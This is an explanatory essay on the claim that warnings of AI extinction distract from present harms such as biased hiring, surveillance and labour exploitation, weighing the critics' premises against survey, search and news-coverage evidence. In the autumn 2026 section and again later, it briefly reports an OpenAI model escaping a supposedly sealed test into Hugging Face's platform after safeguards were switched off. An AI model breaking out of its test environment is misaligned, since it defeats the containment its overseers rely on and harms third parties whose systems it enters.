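# The argument that talk of AI extinction risk distracts from present harms

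## What the argument says and who has made it

Critics of the AI industry argue that warnings of human extinction from AI draw attention, money and lawmaking away from the harm that AI systems do now. Versions of this distraction argument go back about a decade. It spread widely in the spring of 2023, and it returned in September 2026 after employees of AI companies said publicly that their own industry might kill everyone.

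Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. Here the term refers only to such risk from AI. In the usual scenario, a system far more capable than its makers pursues an aim they did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Software that scores job applications, for example, may have learned from past decisions to favor certain wording, so a woman whose résumé contains words more typical of women gets a lower score and probably never finds out. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, writing on Schneier on Security (2023), include such hiring bias among current harms, along with racist policing and the traumatic, low-paid work that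 contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI.

Two loose groups hold these concerns. The AI safety community is made up of researchers and advocates who work mainly on preventing catastrophes. The AI ethics community works mainly on present harms, fairness and accountability. Schneier and Sanders call the first group doomsayers and the second reformers, and they name Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Cathy O'Neil among the reformers.

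Taken strictly, the distraction argument is that present harms get less attention, money or lawmaking than they would if nobody talked about extinction. This is hard to check because it requires comparing the actual world with one nobody can observe.

### The spring of 2023

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made an early version of the argument in "There is a blind spot in AI research", a comment published in *Nature* in October 2016. They argued that fears about what AI might do in future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who became one of the best-known critics of talk about extinction risk, told the journalist Gil Duran on his podcast that she had asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. She recalled him answering that climate change would not kill every human and AI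 could (Duran 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*).

Events in 2023 brought AI extinction risk to a mass audience. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, announced that he was leaving Google. He gave his age, 75, as one reason. The other, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, was that he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence.

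Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It had more than 350 signatories, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement as a "coming out" for people who had kept such worries private.

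The distraction argument appeared in the first day's coverage of the statement. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, called the statement self-serving hype and told Popular Science that talk of hypothetical risks distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". DAIR also recirculated its reply to the March letter, in which the group attributed AI's harms to the acts of people and corporations and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Hendrycks thought it reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

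### What the critics of 2023 claimed

Meredith Whittaker left Google in 2019. Fast Company reported that Google pushed her out partly because she had organised employees against the company's contract with the Pentagon for drone vision software. By 2023 she was president of the Signal Foundation. She objected when Hinton described Gebru's concerns on CNN as less "existentially serious" than his own. She found it astonishing that anyone would say this about harms that fall hardest on Black people, women and disabled people, in an answer that Hasnain copied in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. In a passage that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted, she also complained that she had seen no solidarity from Hinton when people inside the industry were trying to organise against harms already happening. Around the same time, she likened the talk of extinction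 to ghost stories in a remark to Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* that OODA Loop reposted.

Gebru's authority on the subject comes partly from how she left Google. She co-led its ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2020 over a paper on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), the paper warned that the models were very expensive, damaged the environment and tended to promote racism. When Gebru and her colleagues said in 2023 that present harms were being neglected in favour of imagined ones, they were also describing what had happened to their own work.

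The fullest statement from this period is *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender. They begin by listing harms: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They give the most space to labour, writing that people who label data to keep chatbots from producing abuse do repetitive and often traumatic work for poor pay, and that employers lay off staff and rehire them for less to correct AI output.

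Hanna and Bender also criticize the research behind the warnings. They write that corporate laboratories publish "pseudoscientific research reports that misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their main example is a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers reported finding signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. They also object that nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's claim that GPT-4 solves problems absent from its training data, since OpenAI would not describe those data. They cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 as an example of misdirected policy, and call them toothless. The complaint about secrecy is strong regardless of what the models can do, but much of the rest of their argument depends on the models' abilities. Hanna and Bender hold that language models neither understand nor reason, and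 compare them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers questions at random. If they are right, there is no extinction risk to discuss, and any time a regulator spends on it is wasted. They later expanded their case against AI hype into a book, *The AI Con* (2025).

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and later showed that commercial face-analysis software worked worst on darker-skinned women, argued in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023) that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts the flow of resources and legislative attention. Her version of the crowding-out claim is more exact than most, because she names two things that could in principle be measured. The *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" had made a similar argument in June 2023. It added that the doomsday story suits technology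 companies and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

Yet some of those executives made the same argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in the autumn of 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called doomsday scenarios a distraction from immediate risks such as mass-produced misinformation. Neither had much in common politically with DAIR. A company that sells AI has its own reasons to prefer that legislators not see its product as a possible cause of extinction. Both the industry and its opponents therefore have reasons to make the argument, and we can infer little about a speaker's other views from their agreement with it.

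### The return in autumn 2026

The second wave began in the second week of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing the technology (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Altman and Musk also urged a slowdown.

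The replies came within days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, wrote on 10 September that AI was already doing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also defended Coxon against people who were smearing him, and valued his post as evidence of what staff at the two companies think.

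Natasha Lennard (2026) focused on timing. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, she observed that the chief executives issued their warnings just as opposition to AI was growing across party lines, with protests against data centers and bans on AI in classrooms. She declined to guess what the executives believe, but wrote that, whatever it is, existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". The timing gives some reason to suspect the chief executives' motives, but less reason to suspect those of Coxon, who had just quit. Lennard also noted that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which counts somewhat against the view that the warnings are advertising.

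Others were more willing to attribute motives to the people giving the warnings. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads the warnings as a way for insiders to say that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) presents the hyped threat as a tool for misdirecting both regulation and opposition.

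Gebru took the same view in a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October, two days after President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she accused the companies of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so as to escape liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A month later she told Duran that the warnings carry a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She tied the rhetoric to the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to make, but then said that the companies were also using it as an excuse not to list, which makes the motive she alleges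 hard to test.

In November 2025 Whittaker warned that businesses and consumers were unprepared for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf across other applications and so need access to private data. The "existential threat" in the headline of Nolan (2025), *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat*, is to secure messaging apps. In October 2026 she told the BBC that people have misunderstood AI's risks and that the danger lies in careless use (Mohan, 2026, *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*). In the Serbian edition of the interview, the BBC's *Prava pretnja je nesmotrena upotreba veštačke inteligencije, a ne sama AI* (2026), she dismisses the fear that AI will turn on humanity as scientifically unfounded. The technology journalist Paris Marx said much the same that month in an interview with Goodman (2026), *Regulation Should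 Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*.

The science writer Philip Ball took a position between these. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but their claims poorly supported, and he thought Hubinger's figure was "plucked out of thin air". He wanted laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breaches of copyright and political deepfakes. He also suggested that such talk can divert blame. Earlier in the year an OpenAI model had got out of a supposedly sealed test and into the data platform Hugging Face, and reporters wrote that it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Describing the episode as a machine's rebellion leaves out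 the company's negligence. That criticism is fair, but a system that finds its own way into another company's platform is very different from a Magic 8 Ball, so the episode is evidence for both sides.

The political left was also divided over the argument. David Futrelle (2026) took the opposite side from Lennard in *The Nation* on the same day. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, he told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

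The mildest version came from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. But he argued that if the panic settles on "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to talk about anything else. He expected AI to affect jobs, and he wanted a policy that encourages employers to use it to augment workers instead of replacing them. He also said that AI is damaging schools, though it might become a universal tutor.

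### Three claims under one name

Mollick and Gebru would both say that extinction talk distracts, but they mean different things. Mollick claims only that the warnings divert attention. He makes no accusation against the people giving them, and he thinks the danger they describe deserves worry. Gebru's central claim is that companies use the warnings deliberately, to gain money and favourable rules. Whittaker's remarks to the BBC are mostly about whether the extinction risk is real. Hanna and Bender argue all three points together, which makes their article more forceful, but readers can easily mistake support for one point for support for the others.

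Some of these claims could be true and others false. Companies might try to divert regulators and fail; then Gebru would be right about motive and Mollick wrong about effect. Sincere people might divert attention without wanting to. Ball suspects this of Coxon and Hubinger, and he cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who warns of a "smokescreen" whether or not anyone intends one. And if the risk of extinction is substantial, shifting attention to it may be justified even if other causes suffer somewhat. Hanna and Bender's complaint would then lose much of its basis, but Mollick's would still stand because he already grants the risk.

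## The premises of the argument and the objections to them

The argument needs a premise that explains how warnings about extinction leave people already harmed by AI worse off, such as a woman whose job application a program has marked down. Critics have proposed three: people can attend to only so much, AI companies profit from the warnings, and some people who worry about extinction weigh risks in a way that always favors the far future.

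### Finite attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, gave the fullest version of the first argument soon after the Center for AI Safety released its statement. Three of the four work at universities in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People and institutions have finite attention. Governments pass a limited number of laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders must choose.
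2. People take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so attention collects around a few topics.
3. Extinction is so severe a prospect that it will become one of those topics if prominent people call it a global priority.
4. Regulators, researchers and the public will then do less about surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

Richards and colleagues think most people who raise the alarm are sincere but have not considered the side effects. They want some research on extinction risk from AI to continue, but they oppose ranking that risk beside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They compare it to the risk of an asteroid strike, which could also end the species. Governments spend little on that risk because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more urgent.

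The usual objection to the first premise is that it would apply to every cause. Attention is always finite, so by the same logic a campaign against drunk driving distracts from one for safer junctions, and an appeal for malaria nets distracts from cancer research, yet hardly anyone complains of this. People who make the objection often add that worries about AI usually strengthen each other. Someone who hears that AI might escape its makers' control is unlikely to feel calmer about AI reading her medical records. An editor who finds that frightening AI stories attract readers may commission more of them in place of stories on unrelated subjects, such as house prices.

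Richards and colleagues also feared that extinction talk would divert attention from climate change, war, pandemics and migration crises. This fear is in tension with the fear that such talk diverts attention from AI's present harms. Both could happen at once, but the more attention comes from outside AI, the less has to come from present harms. Attention taken from climate change would also add to the total for AI, and present harms may get part of that gain.

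To prove that talk of extinction crowds out coverage of present harms, a critic would have to show that there would have been more such coverage without it. In an invented example, newspapers run 100 stories a month about AI, all on present harms. Extinction then becomes news, and the total rises to 160, of which 40 concern extinction. The share on present harms falls from 100% to 75%, but their number rises from 100 to 120. If the popularity of chatbots alone would have raised that number to 150, extinction talk reduced coverage of present harms by 30 stories a month. If it would have raised the number to only 110, extinction talk added ten. The share and number of stories on present harms are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether crowding out occurred.

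Critics can answer that newspaper coverage is the wrong thing to measure, because newspapers can print more about AI while the agenda, staff and money for AI policy grow slowly. A legislature may have only a few advisers who understand the subject and time for one large bill. Richards and colleagues add that rules written with superintelligence in mind may suit other problems badly. For instance, limits on the open release of models and training data might help keep AI systems under human control, but might also hinder people who want to inspect those systems or break up monopolies.

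*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives examples of such money and staff. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, put $336 million into AI safety research. Its fellowship program placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. These examples fit the argument better than headlines do, since a senator can have only a limited number of advisers. But they don't show that the money and staff would otherwise have gone to present harms. Without its worry about extinction, Open Philanthropy might have spent the money on pandemics rather than on auditing hiring software, and Katz's position in Heinrich's office is little evidence of what he advised.

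### Corporate interest

The second version starts from the companies:

1. AI companies gain when investors, customers and officials believe that their systems are immensely powerful.
2. Warnings of extinction spread that belief and make executives look like the people who best understand the danger.
3. Governments therefore give executives a seat at the policy table and accept their promises in place of laws.
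4. The companies escape responsibility for harms they already cause.

In the third step, Gebru accuses the companies of regulatory capture. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she points to liability under existing laws as an alternative that needs no new AI statute. Bender made the first two steps in a May 2026 BBC interview, which Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes. She called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

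Events in September 2026 looked much like the third step. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI's risks. Six days later, according to Goodman, Trump praised the executives' brilliance at the signing of the voluntary standards and promised to keep America's lead. But presidents invite the heads of very valuable companies to the White House for many reasons, and these men would probably have been invited even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

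Warning that a product could destroy us would also be a strange way to advertise it. Tobacco and energy companies spent decades playing down the dangers of their products. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), when Coxon's post spread, the question that reached lawmakers and investors was why anyone is racing toward a technology that its builders think could destroy us. A company that wanted regulators to leave it alone would be unlikely to raise that question.

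The critics can reasonably reply that a cigarette maker gained nothing from telling people that cigarettes were powerful, whereas an AI company does gain from saying this about AI. Loi and colleagues add that a distant catastrophe costs the companies little, because their profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A court ruling on discrimination, by contrast, can cost them money this year. Lennard notes that the people who gain from spending on AI safety are likely to be the same people who gain from the AI boom. This reply works well for vague warnings about a remote future, but less well for a call to slow development now, which would cut into revenue if governments acted on it.

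The word "capture" is also a problem because it covers opposite outcomes. Weak voluntary rules spare the companies trouble, but strict rules can help them too if only large firms can afford to comply. A critic who counts both as proof of capture should say what sort of rule would count against it. One possible answer, based on Gebru's standard, is a rule that exposed companies to liability for harm, since it would be hard to describe that as favoring them.

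### From four effects to distraction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to put what critics had written in the press into logical order. They are mostly philosophers at European universities, but one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. That is a reason to check their evidence with some care. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

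- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future developments.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from those harms.

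Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction drove the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then gave people more reason to worry. In any case, more investment could fund work on both kinds of risk. They attribute the executives' prominence to their existing power and resources, and point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement.

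Critics of the argument cite two examples about the framing of public discussion. Google took Gemini's image feature offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which chief executive Sundar Pichai called "unacceptable". OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted everyone to talk about danger. On lawmaking, the critics note that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

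Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if all four effects were real, talk of extinction risk would not necessarily distract from present harms, because one cause does not always lose the attention and resources that another gains. For this point, they rely partly on a 2023 review of the evidence by Erich Grunewald. They conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported".

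Despite that verdict, they concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms, although they think such lobbying is common in business and does not come from fear of extinction. They also concede that very abstract talk about systems that do not yet exist could distract from current harms if it openly belittled them. And they accept that some choices force a trade-off. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing about the danger and prefer to put the effort elsewhere.

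Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Newsom's veto shows that the bill's supporters lost, but legislators had already spent time on the bill, and critics say that time is scarce. Pichai's apology is only one incident. A bigger problem is that Swoboda and colleagues ask whether extinction talk causes executives to dominate policy, and Gebru's argument doesn't depend on that. Companies may already have the power and use extinction talk to exercise it. A test would have to show whether officials treated companies more leniently because they had heard about extinction, and none of the examples above does so.

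### Override

The third version concerns a way of reasoning. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in what we decide now. Many longtermists compare actions by expected value: they multiply how good or bad an outcome would be by how probable it is. Loi and colleagues object to what happens when people combine the two:

1. Future people matter as much as people alive today, and there could be vastly more of them.
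2. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.
3. A tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is therefore worth more than any benefit confined to the present.
4. People who reason this way will never put present harms first, whatever those harms are.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that, if humanity survives, ten thousand trillion people (10¹⁶) will live in the future, and that a research grant would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Its expected value is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion lives. A second grant would save a million people alive today for certain. By this measure, the first grant is ten thousand times better than the second, and better even than a policy certain to save all eight billion people now living. Loi and colleagues conclude that one framework "is designed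 to override the other", so the two sides cannot really talk while that framework dominates.

If we count only people alive today, the first grant is worth 8 billion × 10⁻⁶, or 8,000 lives, and the second is worth 125 times as much. So Loi and colleagues are right that the override depends on longtermism when the probability is very small.

If the probability of extinction is large, the case for reducing it does not depend on valuing future generations. According to Fortune (2026), Hinton puts the odds of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only the next decade. If the risk is 10% and some measure would lower it to 9%, the expected saving among people alive today is 1% of eight billion, or 80 million lives. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* similarly argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be an absolute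 disaster for the eight billion people now alive, whatever one makes of arguments about the astronomical future.

Loi and colleagues would dispute the 10%. They argue that a probability for a coin is based on many tosses, while a probability of superintelligence is based on expert opinion about something that has never happened. This is a fair complaint about precision. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune that her own estimate is "not zero" and that anything beyond that is a guess. But the same uncertainty means that nobody knows the probability is tiny.

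The critics' other objection is more fundamental. They hold that a benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, even when the calculated total reaches 80 million. This is a serious objection to deciding ethical questions by multiplication, but it gives no reason to ignore extinction, because killing everyone would violate everyone's rights.

### How much turns on the size of the risk

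The disagreement about distraction may really be about how large the danger is. If everyone agreed that the chance of extinction was one in a billion, hardly anyone would want a regulator to spend a day on it, whereas few would object to it taking a quarter of the headlines if the agreed chance were 20%. Richards and colleagues compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of hell makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. The comparison holds only if the probability of extinction is very low, which people who worry about extinction deny.

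The philosopher Huw Price thinks the critics are wrong about who bears the burden of proof. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers warned that cold could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while its engineers put the chance nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Hinton's lower figure of 10% is a million times higher than that.

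Price uses the 2023 *Nature* editorial as his main example of people dismissing a danger they lack the expertise to rule out. A familiar worry is that avoiding every tiny chance of a huge disaster would rule out almost everything. Price replies that the probabilities experts claim for AI are far from tiny. He argues that the burden of proof lies with those who would set the danger aside, but he does not say that the experts are right.

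This is a good argument against ignoring extinction, but it does not show how to divide a budget. A legislator could accept all of it and still take up hiring software first, because she knows what to put in a rule on hiring software and has no idea how to write one for superintelligence. She cares how much good the next month of work would do, which depends only partly on the size of the risk. Price grants that time and money are finite, but he thinks this favours a single community that works on both kinds of risk, with less waste from specialization.

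Richards and colleagues also claim an asymmetry, in the opposite direction. They write that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, and that "the converse is not true." The second claim is hard to defend. If advisers and laws are as scarce as they say, then spending a month on facial recognition takes that month away from work on containing advanced systems. They can dismiss that loss only because they already think extinction is very unlikely. This disagreement therefore depends on the size of the risk, while Mollick's complaint does not, since he grants the danger.

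### Harms on both sides of the line

The argument assumes that we can tell present harms from existential ones, which autonomous weapons make difficult. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens by noting that AI already kills people, because armed forces increasingly use it to direct weapons with little human oversight. Jacobin's editors present this as a reality that talk of doomsday obscures. Yet Richards and colleagues find only a few ways in which a superintelligent system could kill on a vast scale, and one of them is control over weapons of mass destruction. They add that a flawed and fairly stupid system in charge of nuclear weapons might be just as dangerous. A law that kept humans in command of weapons would therefore address both concerns.

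Two resignations from Google DeepMind show the same overlap among people. The engineer Sofia Liguori left over the company's current military contracts, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her reasons with speculative fears of an apocalypse. But Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had resigned a few months earlier. Kanchwala (2026), in *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*, reported his objection that Google's deal with the Pentagon had no safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. Turner said he had fought the deal from inside the company for months. His case is evidence against the claim that the safety community cares only about hypothetical machines.

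Turner's account also gives the critics some support. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes trying to enlist eminent AI scientists at a conference, and he criticises them for their silence. He anticipates the defence that they were saving their political capital. If that was why they stayed silent, and if they were saving it for the fight against extinction, then worry about a future harm led influential people to hold back on a present one. Counting newspaper stories would not detect this kind of crowding out.

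AI agents that act outside their instructions make it even harder to separate present harms from extinction risk. When OpenAI's model got out of its test and into Hugging Face's systems, it caused an ordinary present harm, with a victim and a company whose negligence a court could examine. The break-in was also a small instance of what the extinction scenarios describe. Someone counting news stories would have to classify it as one or the other. If ten of the 40 extinction stories in the earlier example were about the break-in, counting them as present-harm stories instead would raise the share on present harms from 75% to 81% without any change in the coverage itself.

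## Evidence on public concern, news coverage, funding and law

Researchers can test the effects of talk about AI extinction on a small scale by choosing who reads about it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. For newspapers, foundations and legislatures, we have only records of what they did. These are harder to interpret because we can't observe what they would have done without the talk of extinction.

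### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on one topic: catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines, which were real, in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

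In their first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans to rate how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. They then realized that the answers might reflect both how probable an outcome was and how much it would matter. So in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it happened. In June they put all three questions to another 4,800 Americans.

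The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read about extinction. The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass that threshold by chance even if all were false.

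| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The first two rows are somewhat against the critics' argument. In the first study, people who had read about extinction became more willing to believe that AI causes present harms, as we would expect if the two worries strengthen each other. The third row includes a result in the critics' favor. Participants in the second study thought present harms would matter less after reading about extinction, but the result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance by 0.001.

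That fall did not recur in the third study. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42 but compatible with one of 0.1. The results may differ because the studies were designed differently. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each person rated one present harm picked at random, whereas people in the third study rated all of them. The paper's title is a little stronger than these results justify. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more cautiously that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

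Participants generally thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, but rated the impact of the two about equally. The similar impact ratings are odd if the catastrophes include human extinction, which suggests that the ten-point scale measures alarm only roughly.

The experiments also tested a weaker kind of competition than the one critics describe. The five headlines about extinction did not replace other news, because the comparison group read nothing, whereas a front-page story about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests. Participants could also rate every harm highly, while a foundation has to divide a limited budget. The experiments measured one brief exposure among people who take online surveys, so they cannot show what months of coverage would do, or how editors, funders and legislators choose.

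The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

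Nobody seems to have published a replication, and more recent studies of persuasion have had other aims. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but the questions were about extinction risk and how much priority to give it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to learn which would mobilize them.

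### Searches and news coverage

Erich Grunewald's December 2023 review, on which Swoboda and colleagues partly relied, seems to be the first systematic search for crowding out. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety community than to the ethics one. His data cover only the first months after AI extinction risk became a popular subject, so they are now mostly of historical interest, but they illustrate why the question is difficult.

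Grunewald took Google search data from January 2022 onward and made three assumptions:

- general interest in AI drives searches about extinction as well as searches about present harms;
- searches about extinction may in turn affect searches about present harms;
- the other influences on each kind of search are unrelated to one another.

If these assumptions hold, we can compare periods with the same general interest in AI but different levels of interest in extinction, and attribute any remaining difference in searches about present harms to extinction talk.

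The results were mixed. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4. Most other estimates, including those for Gebru, Whittaker and algorithmic bias, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

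The third assumption is the weakest. A Senate hearing at which witnesses discussed both extinction and copyright would prompt searches for both, and the model's results would wrongly suggest that one caused the other. The rise in searches for Bender may be a real effect, but it does not necessarily help the causes she works on. People may look her up because she is a well-known opponent of talk about extinction, then read nothing about data workers. The same applies to the followers that Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gained on Twitter, in sudden jumps, around the time extinction reached the news.

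Interest in present harms has grown since 2023, but it might have grown more without talk of extinction. Grunewald's figures include a possible case of this. Searches about copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after extinction became a popular subject, even though the estimated effect of extinction talk on them was negative. Searches for Bender fell slightly overall, although the estimated effect was positive.

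Extinction risk had not come to dominate news coverage of AI up to late 2024. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks featured in 7.24% of the articles, compared with 50.6% for societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks. An article could count in several categories.

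Coverage of particular harms gives neither side as clear a case. Discrimination and bias, among the best-documented harms of AI, appeared in 13% of the articles. Extinction received more than half as much coverage as that, and almost four times as much as environmental damage, which appeared in 1.86%. Right-leaning outlets covered extinction more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

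Allaham and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the articles, and about 15% of the 1,060 classifications they checked were plainly wrong. It did so badly on risks to do with social structure and power that they left that category out of the analysis. This omission matters here because concentrated power is one of the critics' main concerns. Paywalls and missing pages also kept them from collecting nearly three quarters of the articles they had selected.

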